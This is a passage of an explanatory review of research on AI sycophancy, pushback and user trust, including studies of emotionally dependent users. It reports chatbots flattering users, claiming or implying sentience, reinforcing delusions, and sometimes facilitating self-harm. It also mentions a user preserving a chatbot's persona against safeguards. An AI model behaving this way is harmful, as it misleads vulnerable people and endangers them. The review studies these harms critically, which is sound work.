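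In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. The table shows the estimated difference between the two versions on seven-point scales. Positive numbers mean scores were higher with the approving version.

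| Approval minus disapproval | Imagined dilemma, style varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

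"Repair" here means apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. The same pattern appeared in people's letters, where 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

The effects on people's judgement were much smaller when they discussed their own conflicts. Participants had presumably thought about those conflicts before, so eight exchanges with a chatbot were less likely to change their views. The conflicts were also mild. In a preprint with the same title, which covers only two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, and for ambiguous ones so that people's beliefs could change. Nobody had established that these participants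 were in the wrong, so the disapproving chatbot may sometimes have been unfair to them.

### Both kinds of trust were lower

Cheng and colleagues measured performance trust and moral trust separately, so they could have detected a gain in one even if the other fell. Participants rated the assistant lower on both when it disapproved than when it approved, and by almost the same amount, so there was no sign that they gave it credit for honesty.

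The worked example with Bayes' rule suggests why. An objection is evidence of honesty only to someone who suspects flattery, and most of these participants seem not to have suspected it. Cheng and colleagues report that people often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, approval also had more influence on people who thought its author was objective.

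Briggs and Wasylyshyn's warehouse robot did gain moral trust by refusing an order, but the people who rated it had not given the order. Similarly, if the analyst read about a stranger who had skipped a birthday dinner, she might well admire an assistant that took the brother's side.

The loss of trust was smaller than one might expect from criticism of people's own conduct. In the live chats, the gap in performance trust was about 7% of the scale's length. Naveed and Fain's participants, who talked about plastics and the four-day week, rated the objective chatbot below the baseline by 13% of their scale's length. The questionnaires differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that people lose more trust in an assistant for judging their behaviour than for disputing their politics. The objective chatbot's blunt manner could explain the difference.

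Trust also did not predict influence. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated its author about 1.1 points higher on moral trust than those who believed it came from an AI system. But the supposed source had no detectable effect on how much the reply changed their view of who was right or their willingness to apologise. People who say they don't much trust a chatbot's opinion of their family quarrels may still be influenced by it.

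### When people keep the opinion and reject the adviser

Atakan Atamer, Olivia Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave each of 482 US adults one of three hypothetical dilemmas with no right answer: a conflict between a partner and one's family, whether to forgive a partner who cheated, or whether to voice a preference that one's friends don't share. Participants chose what to do, then rated how strongly they believed in the choice before and after reading an AI response that supported or challenged their reasoning. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* summarises their article, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*.

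The AI made people more confident when it supported their reasoning, but did not significantly reduce their confidence when it challenged them. Compared with the people it supported, those it challenged saw it as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

The summary gives no effect sizes, so the challenge may have had a small effect that the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. If about half the participants received each kind of response, the study had a good chance of detecting an average change in confidence of a fifth of a standard deviation. It would therefore probably have detected a large fall.

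A perfectly consistent reasoner couldn't respond like this. If agreement makes her more confident, disagreement must make her less confident, because her confidence beforehand must equal the average of her possible confidence levels afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The more she expects agreement, the more disagreement should lower her confidence. Suppose the analyst is 70% sure that skipping the dinner was justified. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant will agree, which would raise her confidence to 75%. Disagreement should then lower it to 50%, since 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%.

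People's ratings of how strongly they believe something aren't probabilities, so the calculation doesn't prove that anyone made an error. But it does show why it is odd to count an adviser's support and ignore its objections. Someone who does this in every conversation will grow steadily more confident whatever the assistant says.

The participants seem to have found fault with the adviser instead. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a preprint with a similar result, in which participants across three experiments viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased.

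People can dismiss an objection at work too, but there they sometimes find out later that it was right. If the analyst decides that the assistant doesn't understand retail, she still has to explain the forty openings when a director counts the shops. If she decides that a machine can't understand brothers, she is unlikely to find out that she was wrong, unless perhaps her brother shows her.

She might also be right to ignore the assistant's opinion. It is based only on what she typed, which didn't mention that her brother skipped her last three birthdays or that he laughed about it the next day. Ignoring it is a mistake only if she would have welcomed an equally uninformed opinion in her favour.

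### Affirmation and pushback need separate tests

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but did not test a neutral reply, which they list as a limitation. Their trust gap of roughly half a point could therefore mean that approval raised trust, that disapproval lowered it, or both. If approval caused the whole gap, a developer who removed flattery without adding criticism would lose about half a point of trust. If disapproval caused it, the same change would not affect trust.

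Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, designed their experiments to separate the two. Their five preregistered studies had 3,075 participants, all US adults recruited through Prolific. They used up to three assistants, all running on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format:

- The sycophantic assistant had instructions to agree with the user's views and support them.
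- The neutral assistant had to present several perspectives without taking a side. Because models tend to flatter even when nobody asks them to, a second pass through the model removed any affirming language from its replies.
- The challenging assistant had the neutral one's instructions plus a hidden exchange at the start, in which a supposed user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

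Comparing the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one tests the effect of affirmation, while comparing the challenging assistant with the neutral one tests the effect of pushback. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a challenging one, which mixes the two effects.

However, it is hard to build an assistant that users experience as neutral. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. If the analyst says that her brother is sulking and asks how to word a text to him, an assistant that just drafts the text has implicitly accepted that he is sulking. The neutral assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies offered other perspectives, which should reduce this problem, but some users may still have taken its replies as approval.

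The evidence is mixed on whether support or challenge has more effect on people's judgement. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. This suggests that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving replies prompting people to apologise who otherwise wouldn't have. Atamer and colleagues' results suggest the reverse, since support changed people's confidence and a challenge didn't.

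The two results may be compatible, because blaming someone else is different from feeling sure of one's own choice. People in the Michigan study were also judging invented situations, so changing their minds had no consequences for them. Nobody yet knows how much of the harm that Cheng and colleagues attribute to sycophancy would disappear if assistants merely stopped taking sides.

### Three weeks of being challenged

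Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment for three weeks, while most experiments on pushback last minutes. Their sample of 1,364 people matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to one of the three assistants or to a control group without one. Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics, each about something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The assistants had no memory of earlier conversations.

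The sycophantic assistant made people feel more understood and more certain of their views than the challenging one did. They also found its conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and said more often that they would act on its advice. As with Carro's flattering chatbot, the last result is weak evidence about reliance, because a sycophantic assistant mostly advises people to do what they already had in mind.

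People also rated the neutral assistant, which neither contradicted nor affirmed them, below the sycophantic one on all of these measures except certainty, including how understanding and helpful it seemed. The challenging assistant may therefore have been rated lower mostly because it didn't affirm people, and its objections may have lowered its ratings only a little further.

In their main text, Ibrahim and colleagues report only comparisons with the sycophantic assistant, not the comparison between the challenging and neutral assistants that would test pushback directly. People were significantly less certain with the challenging assistant than with the sycophantic one, but the difference in certainty between the neutral and sycophantic assistants was not significant. This hints that objections make people less sure of themselves, but one difference can be significant and another not,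 even when the two are nearly the same size.

Participants at least tolerated being challenged. About 84% of those with an assistant finished all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ detectably between the three assistants. A user hurt by every objection might have quit. However, participants earned about $12 an hour and a $10 bonus for finishing, so some may have kept using an assistant they would otherwise have abandoned.

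The trial's main findings compare a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, so they don't show how an assistant that argues with people affects them. At the end of each week, the researchers asked people how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though it spent no less time with other people. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory.

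None of the outcomes was a trust scale. An inclination to ask the assistant again is probably closer to reliance than to trust, because people might return to an assistant for comfort without thinking it especially capable or honest.

### Choosing between three assistants

In the last of the five studies, 500 people each described a personal situation and had three exchanges about it with each of the three assistants, in random order. They saw the assistants only as Models A, B and C, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

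The article's figures also show roughly how many participants chose the challenging assistant. The sycophantic assistant received 273 of 500 votes and the test statistic for the three-way choice is 103.35, so the other two assistants must have received about 125 and 102 votes. Either a fifth or a quarter of participants therefore chose the challenging assistant, and a similar share chose the neutral one. The 23-vote gap between them could easily be due to chance.

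Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to isolating how pushback affects people's preferences, and it suggests that the effect is small. Participants clearly wanted affirmation, but when an assistant didn't offer it, they seem to have cared much less whether it argued with them or stayed impartial.

Participants also gave reasons for their choice. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups did not differ detectably in how often they said their favourite gave the most useful advice.

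Some people called a challenging assistant objective, whereas the participants in Hedrih's account thought disagreeing chatbots were biased. The first description comes from the minority who liked being challenged, and the other 400 or so participants might have described the same assistant quite differently. The difference may also arise because participants could compare three replies to the same problem. The analyst might think a reply that calls her behaviour understandable is impartial until she reads two others that mention her brother.

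After three exchanges, people can tell which assistant is pleasant but not whether its advice was any good. Their choice also had no consequences. Someone might choose differently after using a challenging assistant for a month, apologising to her brother on its suggestion and finding that the apology worked, but nobody has studied this.

### Is it the subject or the baseline?

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who were making decisions with money at stake, slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, who were talking about their lives, preferred the sycophantic one by a wide margin. One could conclude that people want accuracy when money is at stake but sympathy when they talk about personal conflicts.

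That may be true, but the two experiments also compared flattery with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already fairly agreeable, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues removed the affirming language from their neutral assistant, making it less agreeable than the GPT-4o people could have used at home. If current models already give people about as much validation as they want, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, people would object to losing it and gain little from more, whatever the subject. That would explain the results of both experiments and of Naveed and Fain's.

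To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would need to offer the same three assistants, plus an unmodified one, to people discussing a forecast and to people discussing a problem with a brother. If the topic matters, the sycophantic assistant should do better than the unmodified one only among people discussing a brother.

### Feeling understood as part of the service

Ibrahim and colleagues do have evidence that personal conversations involve a desire for emotional support that forecasts mostly don't. They first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. People rated understanding and care about three-quarters of a standard deviation more important from someone close, and the difference was almost as large for reassurance about their strengths. Ratings for practical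 advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ between the two sources.

People say that they go to a machine for advice and to their friends for sympathy. Another 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one got higher ratings for emotional support and for making participants feel valued, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations, but about the same rating for information. Yet when people later had a free choice, most chose the sycophantic assistant. Similarly, the technology workers whom Adavi and colleagues interviewed said they valued being challenged, but they trusted responses that repeated their own ideas.

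If users want partly to be understood, a low rating for an assistant that challenges them is harder to interpret. An analyst who marks down the forty-shops reply is misjudging a tool that did its job, but someone who wanted comfort after a quarrel and got a list of flaws in her reasoning has a fair complaint, even if the list was correct. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to ask people beforehand what they wanted.

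An assistant could also try to provide both. It could tell the analyst that an unfinished memo the night before a board meeting must have felt more urgent than a dinner, and then ask when her brother found out that she wasn't coming. The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes close to testing this, because some participants read disapproval in a warm, human style and others in a machine-like one.

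Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to apologise, but it did affect moral trust. When the reply was machine-like, moral trust was about 0.6 points higher after approval than after disapproval. When the reply was warm, this gap shrank by an estimated 0.57 points, to almost nothing. This assumes that the 0.6-point estimate refers to the machine-like replies, as is usual in such an analysis. The reduction was only just statistically significant, and warmth did not detectably narrow the gap in performance trust or willingness to return.

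If the result holds up, it has two possible explanations. Warmth may make disapproval seem well meant, in which case developers could make pushback less damaging to trust by changing its tone. Or warmth may make approval seem like flattery, as compliments apparently did when Sun and Wang's chatbot gave way, in which case warmth removed the approving assistant's advantage without helping the disapproving one.

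## Whether workplace findings apply to emotionally dependent users

A man who has talked to a chatbot every night since his divorce might tell it that nobody else understands him and that he has decided to stop speaking to his sister. If the chatbot disagrees, he has more to lose than the analyst did when her assistant brought up the forty shops, because he may have nobody else to talk to that evening, while she could finish her memo without the assistant.

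Users are emotionally dependent on an AI system when they rely on it for comfort or companionship and find that reliance hard to reduce or replace. Many people confide in chatbots without being dependent on them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 4% did so daily, and some of those could probably stop without much trouble.

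### How researchers measure dependence

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence with the ADS-9, a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, in a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. Problematic use was scored separately, since someone can spend too much time on a chatbot without feeling attached to it.

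After their survey, Kirk and colleagues had the same people talk to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the system tried to form a relationship with the user and others avoided one. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the conversations had finished and said whether they wished they could talk to the AI between sessions.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. Their average sadness rating was 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for those who didn't. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of use as in a separate group that had only one conversation, which suggests that politeness wasn't the only reason.

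Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern found in addiction. They report that 23% of participants showed these "signals of dependency formation". This doesn't mean that 23% were dependent, because the classification used only the direction of each person's trend, so a tiny rise in sadness and a tiny fall in liking were enough. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access.

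### What the comparison with work assumes

Applying the workplace findings to the divorced man requires five assumptions:

- Dependent users react to pushback in much the same way as the people in the experiments.
- They receive the same kind of pushback.
- Trust means the same thing to them.
- Reactions over a few minutes predict reactions over months.
- They are as free as the participants to leave.

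### Similar people

Even a large experiment can miss a bad reaction among a small group. Suppose 5% of users are emotionally dependent, and pushback lowers their trust by 0.8 points but raises everyone else's by 0.2. The average effect is then 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8 = +0.15 points, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that pushback builds trust.

The drop in this invented example would be hard to detect in the studies discussed so far. A group of 50 people, as in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, would include two or three dependent users. A group of 340, about the size of each group in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, would include about 17. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of one point and the researchers knew who was dependent, the larger study would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting the 0.8-point drop, and the smaller one would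 have almost no chance.

The average effect also depends on whether it is calculated per person or per conversation. If each dependent user has ten times as many conversations as anyone else, that 5% of users accounts for about a third of all conversations. The average effect is then −0.14 points per conversation, although it is still +0.15 per person. A developer could therefore truthfully report that pushback raises trust for the average user, even if it lowers trust in the average conversation.

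Emotional use seems to be very unevenly spread among users. Phang and colleagues used automatic classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for support in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users showed most of these signs rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people.

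In the four-week trial, the people who used ChatGPT most became more dependent and socialised less. The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused these changes, because the researchers set only a minimum daily usage time. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more.

Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that a vulnerable minority reacts very differently from everyone else. In a planned test of whether sycophancy affected some participants more than others, weak social networks, an agreeable personality and prior trust in AI advice made no detectable difference to its effect on any of the trial's four primary outcomes. If sycophancy worked mainly on lonely people, it should have drawn participants with weak social ties towards the AI for advice more than it drew others.

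This weakens the simple view that isolation makes people vulnerable, but it provides little evidence about dependence. The participants were not selected for being dependent, and dependence differs from having few friends. The divorced man might have a large family he has stopped confiding in, and someone with no friends might use a chatbot only for recipes.

The tests also had limited statistical power. The sycophantic and neutral assistants differed detectably on only one of the four primary outcomes, people's preference for the AI over friends and family as a source of advice. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even if that entire effect had come from the half of participants with the weakest ties, the trial would have had only about a 70% chance of detecting this. The tests also examined flattery rather than the effect of pushback on trust.

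Phang and colleagues found that, among people who scored high on dependence early in the trial, those assigned an engaging voice became less dependent than those assigned text. A livelier personality therefore doesn't necessarily worsen dependence. But the early scores weren't a true baseline, because the researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, when the voice could already have affected it.

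### Similar pushback

When an AI assistant pushes back on an analyst, it disputes a number or a plan. A chatbot could push back in the same way on a divorced man who depends on it emotionally, by saying that his plan to cut off his sister may leave him lonelier. But he might also ask whether the chatbot loves him, and an honest answer could cast doubt on the relationship itself. No workplace experiment tested anything like that kind of pushback.

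Du and colleagues distinguish feelings from judgements, which is useful for deciding what pushback should target. A chatbot can accept that the man feels abandoned without accepting that his sister abandoned him. If it also disputes the feeling, he may reasonably conclude that it hasn't understood him.

The studies closest to the situation of emotionally dependent users did not randomly vary pushback. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship. Phang and colleagues had people chat with an AI by text or with one of two voice personalities, and assigned them personal topics, practical topics or no topic. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They varied whether its instructions emphasised safety, whether its advice was practical or general, and whether it had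 information about the user.

Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance found that Claude's replies failed twice as often when users argued. The study was not randomised, but the finding is still relevant because a dependent user who wants validation may keep arguing until they get it.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues varied agreement indirectly, by making Meta's Llama-3.1-70B more or less relationship-seeking. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal calculations that strengthens or weakens a trait. As relationship-seeking increased, the model's sycophancy on a standard test rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest. The trial used a narrower range of settings, but the warmer versions probably agreed with people more. Those versions also joked, showed emotion and claimed to have had experiences, so the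 effects can't be attributed to agreement.

Preparatory tests by Kirk and colleagues also expose a weakness in the usual way of making an assistant challenge its users, which is to write instructions in a prompt. When simulated users asked the model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, models controlled by prompts moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models with a strong steering vector moved less than a quarter of a point. Someone who depends on an assistant's approval has a much stronger reason than a crowdworker to talk it out of disagreeing.

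Conversation logs give some idea of what emotionally dependent users may hear instead of pushback. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. These people, or in some cases their families, had reported psychological harm, and many came to the study through a support group. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking.

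A language model labelled the messages, and on a sample its labels matched the researchers' majority view 78% of the time. It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. That category included summaries of what the user had said, which a good listener also gives, so the total probably overstates the flattery. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot was sentient. When users faced evidence against their beliefs, chatbots sometimes explained it away.

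The logs don't include people who had similar conversations and came to no harm, so they can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions or that pushback would have prevented them. But the people in this sample, who were in serious trouble, exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages each with a chatbot and got agreement most of the time.

### Similar meaning of trust

An analyst trusts her AI assistant if she thinks it is competent and honest. When a divorced man who relies on a chatbot for emotional support says he trusts it, he may mean that it won't judge him, or that it will still be there tomorrow. Both could rate their trust at 6 out of 7 on the same survey question. If the AI then objected to something they said, her rating might rise because the objection showed that it had checked her figures, while his might fall because the chatbot had always taken his side before.

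Kirk and colleagues found that people can feel more attached to an AI system without finding it more useful. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about five points more likeable and seven points more engaging than the colder ones, but no more helpful. They also placed them 14 points closer to the "friend" end of a tool-to-friend scale, and said they felt six points sadder when the week's conversations ended. The paper reports no trust scale. A single trust rating could have combined the unchanged helpfulness with the greater friendliness.

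Someone who is attached to a chatbot may also forgive its dishonesty. One of Moore and colleagues' participants considered whether the chatbot had lied, but excused it because it might not have known, and wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". The participant treated the possible lie as a test of loyalty, whereas an analyst who caught her assistant lying about sales figures would have a good reason to stop using it.

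It is hard to predict how emotionally dependent users will respond to pushback. A user who feels loyal to a chatbot might forgive an objection they would resent from a stranger. Or they might feel betrayed because they expected loyalty in return. A trust questionnaire designed for automated systems would probably not measure either reaction.

### Similar length of use and freedom to leave

In the four-week trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. If people get used to disagreement in the same way, an experiment with only one conversation will overestimate how much they mind it.

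But attachment grew over the month. Participants' sadness at the end of the week increased, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions, even as those versions became less engaging. Participants who had used those versions were also about six points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. An experiment that measures people's enjoyment on the first day could therefore miss both the decline in enjoyment and the growth of attachment.

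Four weeks is still short compared with a year of nightly conversations. Participants also talked only at scheduled times, and the topics probably mattered less to most of them than a divorce would. Phang and colleagues suggest that assigning topics and voices may have reduced emotional use, since people who want emotional conversations usually seek them out.

It is unclear whether the analyst or the divorced man can more easily leave an AI system that disagrees. Her company may have chosen the assistant, so she may be less free than he is to replace it, but she can ignore its objections and go home. He is emotionally dependent on his chatbot, so by definition he finds it hard to stop using it. But if it starts to disagree with him, he may not find it hard to download one that doesn't.

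A dependent user can also try to restore the chatbot's old behaviour. One person whose logs Moore and colleagues studied asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Paid participants in experiments on pushback have little reason to do this, so their low dropout rates don't show that dependent users would tolerate the same assistant.

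### When a familiar model disappears

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. In August, when it launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT entirely, then restored it for paying users within days after many people complained. Some said they had lost a friend.

These complaints are good evidence that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, but poor evidence about pushback. People who didn't mind the change had no reason to post about it. Those who did mind had lost a familiar tone, their established ways of working and a product they may have paid for, all at once. GPT-5 also didn't always push back. Moore and colleagues found that it too flattered their participants and supported delusions, though they had too little data to say whether it did so less than GPT-4o.

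People could also prefer GPT-4o without being attached to it. *When AI Gives Advice* compared AI and human answers to requests for advice that people had posted online. Across two studies with 210 participants, experts rated GPT-4o's advice above GPT-5's on effectiveness, warmth, willingness to seek its advice again, and every other measure except sycophancy. The experts had not formed a year-long friendship with the model, so some of the people who complained may have thought its advice was better.

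In November 2024, before the switch, Phang and colleagues gathered more systematic evidence by surveying 4,076 ChatGPT users. Both heavy and ordinary users of its voice mode seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality. The heavy users reported slightly more distress, but the respondents had volunteered to answer a pop-up survey.

In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, fear of losing "their" chatbot came up consistently. Some people developed rituals and coded messages to carry its memory into new sessions and check that it was still the same one. The fear also seemed to feed delusions about the companies that made the models. These people might see even a safety update as an attack on someone they love.

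Losing a companion still differs from being contradicted by one. The divorced man might be devastated if his chatbot vanished but only irritated if it took his sister's side. The complaints about GPT-4o are therefore a reason for developers to be careful about replacing a model suddenly, but they don't show that a model should never disagree with its users.

### The risks of pushing back and of staying agreeable

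Pushback could feel like rejection to someone who came for comfort, and how an assistant delivers it may matter most when the person is already upset. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The cold version had not necessarily disagreed with anyone, but a dependent user who gets a curt objection when upset may react to the coldness before considering the argument.

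An emotionally dependent user might leave an assistant that pushes back, and whether that harms them depends on where they turn next. If they call their sister, the pushback has done them more good than months of comfort. If they move to a more compliant chatbot, they have lost the one that disagreed with them. They may also stop telling anyone what they are thinking. In an experiment that measured only whether people kept using the assistant, all three outcomes would count as the same failure.

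But dependence might deepen without pushback. Du and colleagues argue that constant validation can encourage emotional dependence and weaken independent judgement, though their paper is theoretical and reports no data. Kirk and colleagues' results only partly support this argument. The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, but the effect was largest at a moderate setting and fell at the most intense one, even though sycophancy kept rising.

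Their trial also found no detectable effect of relationship-seeking on people's emotional or social health, so attachment alone may do little harm to most people over a month. It may also do little good, since participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

The stronger reason for pushback is that people act on what chatbots tell them. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that had talked about hobbies. Among people who described their problem as very severe, the figure was 62%. Some participants had probably planned to do the same thing anyway, and nobody checked their answers. Still, if so many people follow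 advice after 20 minutes with a chatbot, a user could easily act on a bad plan that a chatbot endorses every night.

Pushback matters even more when a user holds false beliefs. Moore and colleagues point to psychological models in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people validate it instead of testing it against reality. But psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. So pushback should work best early, while the person still has doubts, and a chatbot that starts to object after months of agreement may be too late. The user might even take the sudden change as proof that somebody has tampered with the chatbot.

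In a crisis, failing to push back can be much more dangerous than losing a user's trust. The logs of the 19 participants, one of whom died by suicide, contained 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

Even in a crisis, a chatbot can offer comfort without endorsing what the person plans to do. The chatbots acknowledged the person's painful feelings in about two-thirds of those cases. Moore and colleagues consider this potentially helpful and distinguish it from indulging fantasies about self-harm. They also caution that chatbots may lack the sensitivity to each patient's circumstances that such conversations require. Nobody has tested whether dependent users accept disagreement more easily when it comes with comfort.

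### Is more trust the right goal?

A fall in trust may be an improvement for someone who trusts a chatbot too much. Suppose a man expects his chatbot's advice about his family to be good 90% of the time, but it is good only 50% of the time. By the calibration ratio, his trust is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times what it should be. If the chatbot admits ignorance a few times and this lowers his expectation to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.2. He is better off, even though his trust rating has dropped by a third.

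High moral trust could be harmful if the chatbot gained it through a falsehood. A man who believes a chatbot loves him has a strong reason to think it means well. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with relationship-seeking versions raised people's ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points out of 100, and their belief that it really is conscious by about five. A developer who aimed only for high trust would have no reason to correct such impressions and might have reason to encourage them.

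Researchers would learn more by asking whether the man can go an evening without the chatbot, whether he still speaks to his sister, and whether he tells anyone else when he feels desperate. Trust would still matter, because he won't listen to a warning from a system he considers hostile, but he would only need to trust it enough to hear the objection.

Researchers can't test all of this by randomly assigning dependent people a flattering or harsh assistant to see who deteriorates. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single conversation and a general sample partly for ethical and safety reasons. They also used a filter to replace potentially harmful advice before participants saw it. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, weekly information about their topics and a long debriefing. Phang and colleagues argue that ChatGPT users should know about and agree to any experiment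 on their emotional well-being.

These precautions protect people but make the evidence less direct. Participants who have agreed to a study of chatbots and well-being may assume that a chatbot's objection is part of the experiment. Someone who believes his chatbot is a conscious being in danger may not volunteer for a study that changes its personality, or may be unable to give meaningful consent.

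Sample size is a smaller obstacle. If pushback lowered dependent users' trust by 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of one point, a trial with about 25 dependent users in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At a prevalence of 5%, researchers would have to screen about 1,000 people to find those 50. They could then compare two replies that clinicians consider safe, such as one that gently disagrees with the man about his sister and one that only asks what she would say. Clinicians would also need to watch for distress, and the researchers would need a rule for stopping the trial if either group got worse.
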